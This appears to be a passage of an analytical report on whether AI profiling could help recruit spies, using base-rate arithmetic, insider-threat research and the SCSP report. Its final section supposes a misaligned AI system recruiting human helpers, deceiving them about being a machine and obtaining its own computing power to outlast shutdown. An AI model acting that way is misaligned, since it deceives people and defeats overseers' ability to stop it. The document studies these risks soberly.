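Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people in a population of 1,000,000 would agree to be recruited, and that a method has a recall of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent. These numbers are invented. The method flags 800 of the 1,000 willing people and 49,950 of the 999,000 others. Only 1.6 percent of the 50,750 people on the list would agree, so a recruiter would have to approach about 63 of them, on average, to get one recruit. With a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the list shrinks to 10,790 people, of whom 7.4 percent would agree.

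So nearly everyone on the list would refuse, even with the better method. But a recruiter who picked people at random would have to approach about 1,000 people for each recruit, so recruitable people are about 16 times more common on the first list than in the population. The method is therefore worth taking seriously, although 98 percent of its choices are wrong and no particular choice should be trusted.

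The table shows the average number of approaches per recruit at different base rates, again with 80 percent recall.

| Share who would agree | Picking at random | 5% false positives | 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 7 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 63 | 13 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 6,250 | 1,250 |

The bottom row uses a real figure from Lang (2022), *Seven science-based commandments for understanding and countering insider threats*. Lang compares the more than 200 Americans convicted of spying since the Second World War with the more than 20 million people who held security clearances, a rate of about 1 in 100,000. The ratio is rough because some of the spies in Herbig's data held no clearance when they offended. It is also probably too low for a recruiter's purposes, since it leaves out spies who were never caught and an unknown number of people who would have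 agreed to spy but were never asked.

### How good the method would have to be

A recall of 80 percent with 5 percent false positives is better than it sounds. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of lie detector tests for the US government, measures accuracy by how well a test separates deceptive people from truthful ones. This is in effect the paired measure Kosinski and colleagues used in their study of Facebook likes, with one deceptive and one truthful person in each pair.

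The council assumed for simplicity that both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width. On that assumption, the method in the example would need a paired score of about 96 percent, or 99 percent for the version with fewer false positives. Kosinski and colleagues' best score for predicting behaviour was 73 percent. A method that predicted willingness to spy equally well could find 80 percent of the willing people, but only by flagging about half of everyone else. The recruiter would then need more than 600 approaches per recruit.

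A recruiter doesn't need to find 80 percent of the willing people, though. If the same weak method flagged only the very highest scorers, it might find 1 percent of the willing people, or ten, in a list of about 700. That is nearly the precision of the original example. The calculation assumes that scores follow bell curves even at the extremes, where real scores often don't, so the true result could be much worse. But a ranking can be good at the top even when the full list is poor, as happened in the first gambling competition.

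The National Academies' *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2002) gives the example of 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. If a test were sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies, about 1,600 people would fail it, almost all of them innocent. According to a summary of the review, a stricter test could cut the number of innocent people who fail to about 40, but it would catch only two spies.

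Missing eight spies is a terrible result for a security office, but a recruiter looking for two willing people among the 10,000 would much prefer the stricter test. About 5 percent of the people it flags would be willing, compared with 0.5 percent for the sensitive test.

### What employers can predict

Employers trying to stop spying face the same arithmetic, but they have much better data. They know who has access to what, and they can interview staff, check their finances, ask their colleagues and record which files they open. If employers could predict well which staff would become spies, that would be a reason to think an outsider might manage cruder predictions.

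Harmful behaviour by insiders seems hard to predict. Schneier (2013), in *Lessons From the FBI's Insider Threat Program*, quotes an FBI official named Reidy, who said the bureau had tried to predict it and ended up with a system that was statistically worse than random. Schneier gives no figures. Reidy probably meant the system was useless, since anyone could improve a system that was reliably worse than random by reversing its answers.

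Baweja, McGrath and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening*, considered whether the US Defense Department should give every applicant a psychological test. They reviewed published research and interviewed nine specialists. They found solid evidence that some traits, such as a tendency toward anger and resentment, are related to attacks by insiders, but they judged that testing everyone would be premature. Testing is expensive, and applicants may lie. Much of the research also looks back at known offenders, and only a small minority of people with the traits ever offend. They recommended starting with the highest-risk jobs and examining further only the people a first test flags.

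Timing is another difficulty. Lang writes that all of the convicted spies except Ana Montes appear to have joined the government without intending to harm it. The others developed money trouble, grievances or divided loyalties later, so a single search would have missed most of them, and a recruiter would have to keep searching. Lang adds that in most insider cases, somebody at work had noticed worrying behaviour. Little of what colleagues see every day, such as a person's mood, gets into open data.

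Lang still considers good predictive models useful because they greatly reduce the number of employees an organisation has to look into. A recruiter would get the same benefit from a list that is mostly wrong but has 16 times the population's share of recruitable people.

Some employers look for suspicious acts rather than suspicious people. *Facade* (2024) describes a system that searches a company's records for unusual access to its resources. In a company that logs 10 million events a day, a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent would produce 10,000 false alerts daily. A recruiter has a harder task because a person's willingness to spy, unlike the opening of a file, may leave no record.

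Language models can also look much more accurate than they are. In *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a test that uses invented company records, DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B both had an F1 score of 0.80 for their final verdicts on insider threats. But DeepSeek had a false-positive rate of 2.1 percent on ordinary activity and escalated three people for review, while Llama had a rate of 81.3 percent and escalated 41. A vendor who quoted only the F1 score could make the two models seem equally useful.

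Employers' failures are a good reason to doubt anyone who claims to predict disloyalty from posts and purchased records, but they don't prove that recruiters would fail too. An employer wants to know who will commit a crime, whereas a recruiter wants to know who would accept an offer, and the second group is probably larger. A recruiter can also ignore the people it misses, while an employer can't ignore the spies it misses.

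### The cost of asking the wrong person

Whether 63 approaches per recruit is acceptable depends on what happens after a refusal. Suppose a recruiter approaches people on the list one at a time, and one report to the authorities would end the operation. If p is the list's precision and q is the chance that someone who refuses also reports the approach, the chance of gaining a recruit before the first report is:

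p / (p + (1 − p)q)

Suppose 10 percent of those who refuse report the recruiter, another invented figure. A recruiter choosing at random would recruit someone before being reported about 1 percent of the time. The list with 1.6 percent precision would raise this to 14 percent, and the list with 7.4 percent precision would raise it to 44 percent.

The reporting rate matters as much as the list. If only 1 percent of the people who refused reported the approach, a recruiter with the 1.6 percent list would succeed 62 percent of the time. No study has measured how often people report real recruitment attempts. The closest figures come from the phishing survey by Francia and colleagues, but people might react differently to a flattering offer of work than to phishing.

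Even the poor first list is more than good enough for someone hiring disposable operatives, because they can survive many reports. The list would lead to about six reports for every recruit, so the recruiter might lose six accounts on a messaging service, which they could replace the same day. Willing people are also likely to be much more common when the job is to photograph a railway, so fewer people would refuse.

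A failed attempt to recruit an insider can do far more damage. Cunliffe describes a Russian operative who tried to pressure an American diplomat by email. The diplomat reported it, and US security officials replied in the diplomat's name and arranged a meeting with the operative. In a Chinese case, a foreign operative known as Feige recruited a low-ranking source, Li, over the messaging service QQ. Investigators later used Feige's old messages to find about 40 more suspected spies. Chinese state media reported the case, so the number may be exaggerated, but it illustrates how one discovery can expose everyone a recruiter has written to.

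A laboratory may also have no willing person to find. If 1 person in 1,000 were willing and a laboratory's 500 employees were typical of the population, there would be a 61 percent chance that none of them was willing. The method in the example would still flag about 25 of them. The list would look much the same whether or not it included someone willing, so the recruiter would have to approach everyone on it to discover that nobody was.

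### Making willing people less rare

An advertisement can narrow the search as much as profiling does. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the advertisement reaches the same million people and 20,000 answer, including 400 of the 1,000 who would agree. Two percent of the people who answer would agree, compared with 1.6 percent of the people on the profiler's list.

If the recruiter then used the profiling method on the applicants, and it worked as well on them as on the whole population, about 25 percent of those it flagged would agree. It would probably work less well, because the applicants would already resemble one another. If most of them needed money, for example, signs of money trouble would not help identify the willing ones. Sorting applicants is still a more promising use of an AI agent than searching a whole country, and fake consultancies already rank the CVs they receive.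 But an advertisement reaches only people who are looking for work, and the engineer a service needs may not be among them.

A recruiter can also get more people to agree by asking for less. Aaltola (2019), in *Geostrategically motivated co-option of social media*, draws on public cases, messages sent to targets and confidential cases in Finland to describe a "ladder" that Chinese recruiters use on LinkedIn. The early steps match those of the fake consultancies, and the recruiters then offer an all-expenses-paid trip to China. The target eventually understands that the work is illicit, but by then the earlier payments can serve as an unspoken threat.

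The recruiter can therefore look for people who would write a report for money, who must be far more common than people who would betray a government, and see how far each of them will go instead of predicting it at the start. Someone who has accepted payment may also be more reluctant to go to the police than a stranger who refused the first message.

### Open countries and closed ones

Aaltola, who was then at the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, thinks that social media has made it much easier to spot people. Recruiters used to depend on experienced officers or trusted contacts inside the target organisation to draw up lists of candidates. He argues that software can now select many people in a chosen field, and officers with local knowledge can judge those who respond. Germany's domestic intelligence service said in 2017 that fake Chinese LinkedIn accounts had approached more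 than 10,000 people, and a leaked French report put the number in France at 4,000.

These figures show that recruiters approached many people, but not that they chose well. Aaltola accepts that the campaign's effectiveness is hard to evaluate, but he concludes that it must have succeeded from China's point of view because it was still running. That doesn't follow, because a campaign that needs few resources can continue for years with few results. In response to the 10,000 approaches, the German service published details of eight fake accounts. If that was most of the damage to the recruiters, their mistakes did them almost no harm.

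The campaign did reach at least one valuable person. Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer, received a LinkedIn message in 2017 from someone who claimed to represent a think tank. His career was failing and he was in serious financial trouble. He was later sentenced to 20 years in prison for giving secrets to Chinese intelligence. Aaltola argues that a careful reader of LinkedIn profiles could find people with sensitive experience whose careers have stalled and who may need money. Mallory fits that description, but Aaltola offers no evidence that the recruiters knew about his finances before they wrote to him.

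Aaltola also recognises that counterintelligence officers will notice a mass campaign and may pose as promising recruits. He suggests recruiters could guard against such plants by checking targets' credit histories, medical data and other records. A well-prepared plant could have convincing records, so these checks would help most against careless ones.

Cunliffe is much less optimistic about Western services recruiting senior officials in Moscow and Beijing, where he thinks their officers have few safe ways to build the trust they need before an approach. This problem, which he calls the "tradecraft paradox", also affects research on a target. Hacking an official's phone might reveal his debts or doubts, but if the local security service discovers the hack, it can feed the officers false information. The hack may also reveal nothing, since some Russian insiders reportedly carry old mobile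 phones and remove the battery before discussing politics.

The formula for reports underestimates the risk to a recruiter in these conditions because it assumes that only people who refuse can expose the operation. In Moscow or Beijing, the security service may be reading the messages of someone who wants to say yes, so contacting the people on a list wouldn't be safe even if all of them would agree.

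Cunliffe relies on Cold War memoirs, leaked documents and press reports, so he can't count the online approaches that nobody discovered. The Chinese case also partly supports the other side, because Li communicated with his recruiter for several years before the authorities caught him. But the two writers disagree mainly because they write about different places. If both are right, AI targeting would help a Chinese service looking for people in Germany more than a Western one looking for people in China.

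### The SCSP report

SCSP wants American intelligence agencies to use AI anyway. Its September 2025 report, *The Digital Case Officer*, drew on unclassified sources and on workshops with intelligence officials, former officers, lawyers and people from the AI industry. This is a reasonable way to find out what informed people expect over the next one to three years, the period the report covers, but it isn't a test. SCSP gives no estimate of how often an AI system would choose the wrong person.

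SCSP expects AI to help at every stage of recruitment. An AI agent would search public and commercial data for people with access, score their suitability and motives, and start conversations under a false identity. SCSP thinks one officer could oversee dozens of these efforts. It also thinks building deep trust with recruits will always require human officers, although elsewhere in the report it expects AI to build rapport and trust through months of conversation. These claims are compatible if AI handles only the early stages, but SCSP doesn't identify where AI's abilities would end.

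SCSP's report opens with a fictional day in 2028, when a system called MARA picks out a frustrated researcher in a foreign ministry, who welcomes its messages within a week. SCSP states that a language model wrote the story. The officer in the story never has to deal with the dozens of people MARA would have wrongly picked. MARA also uses classified data, so even if such a system worked, it wouldn't show what an agent could do with open data alone.

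SCSP wants a human officer to make the final choice of targets, decide whether to recruit them and approve any risky task. These rules would be hard to follow properly with a long list. An officer who spent five minutes on each of the 50,750 people in the example would need more than 4,200 hours, or about two years of full-time work. An agency would therefore have to let the software discard most of the names, and no human would check whether it had discarded the right ones.

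### An AI system recruiting for itself

A *misaligned* AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Such a system might seek human helpers, for example to rent equipment, open accounts or enter a building. SCSP's report, which isn't about misalignment, describes an "unconstrained AI operative" that could choose its own targets within a set of intelligence requirements, decide when to ask them to spy, and try someone else if a target refused. SCSP says this might be possible if technology were the only limit, and gives no example of a system that has done it.

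A misaligned AI would lack an intelligence service's secret files and its records of who had agreed or refused in the past. It also couldn't meet anyone in person, whereas Aaltola thinks the Chinese recruiters probably make their final judgment of a target during the trip to China. It would struggle to offer what a state can, such as asylum or help for a recruit's family after an arrest.

SCSP expects a single AI system to manage hundreds of conversations at once without forgetting a detail. Sixty-three approaches would be a serious burden for an officer but very little work for such a system, so it could work from a much less accurate list.

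An AI system that wrote to thousands of people would also create thousands of potential witnesses who could report it, and investigators could connect its messages if they resembled one another. One report might be enough to stop a system running on its developer's computers, because the developer could read its logs and shut it down. A system that had obtained its own computing power could carry on after losing an account, much as people who hire disposable operatives carry on after losing one of them.

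Scale would also help little if the system needed one particular engineer, since it couldn't make up for a refusal by asking a thousand other people. Scale would help far more in hiring people for small jobs. Many people accept paid work online from clients they have never met, and might not care who the client was or suspect that it was a machine.

Keeping a helper could be harder than finding one. SCSP warns that recruits who discovered they had risked their lives for a machine might feel betrayed and stop cooperating. Some people might instead help an AI system knowingly, out of sympathy or for a large enough reward. Nobody has measured how many would. Without a rough base rate, the formula can't give the number of people such a system would have to ask.
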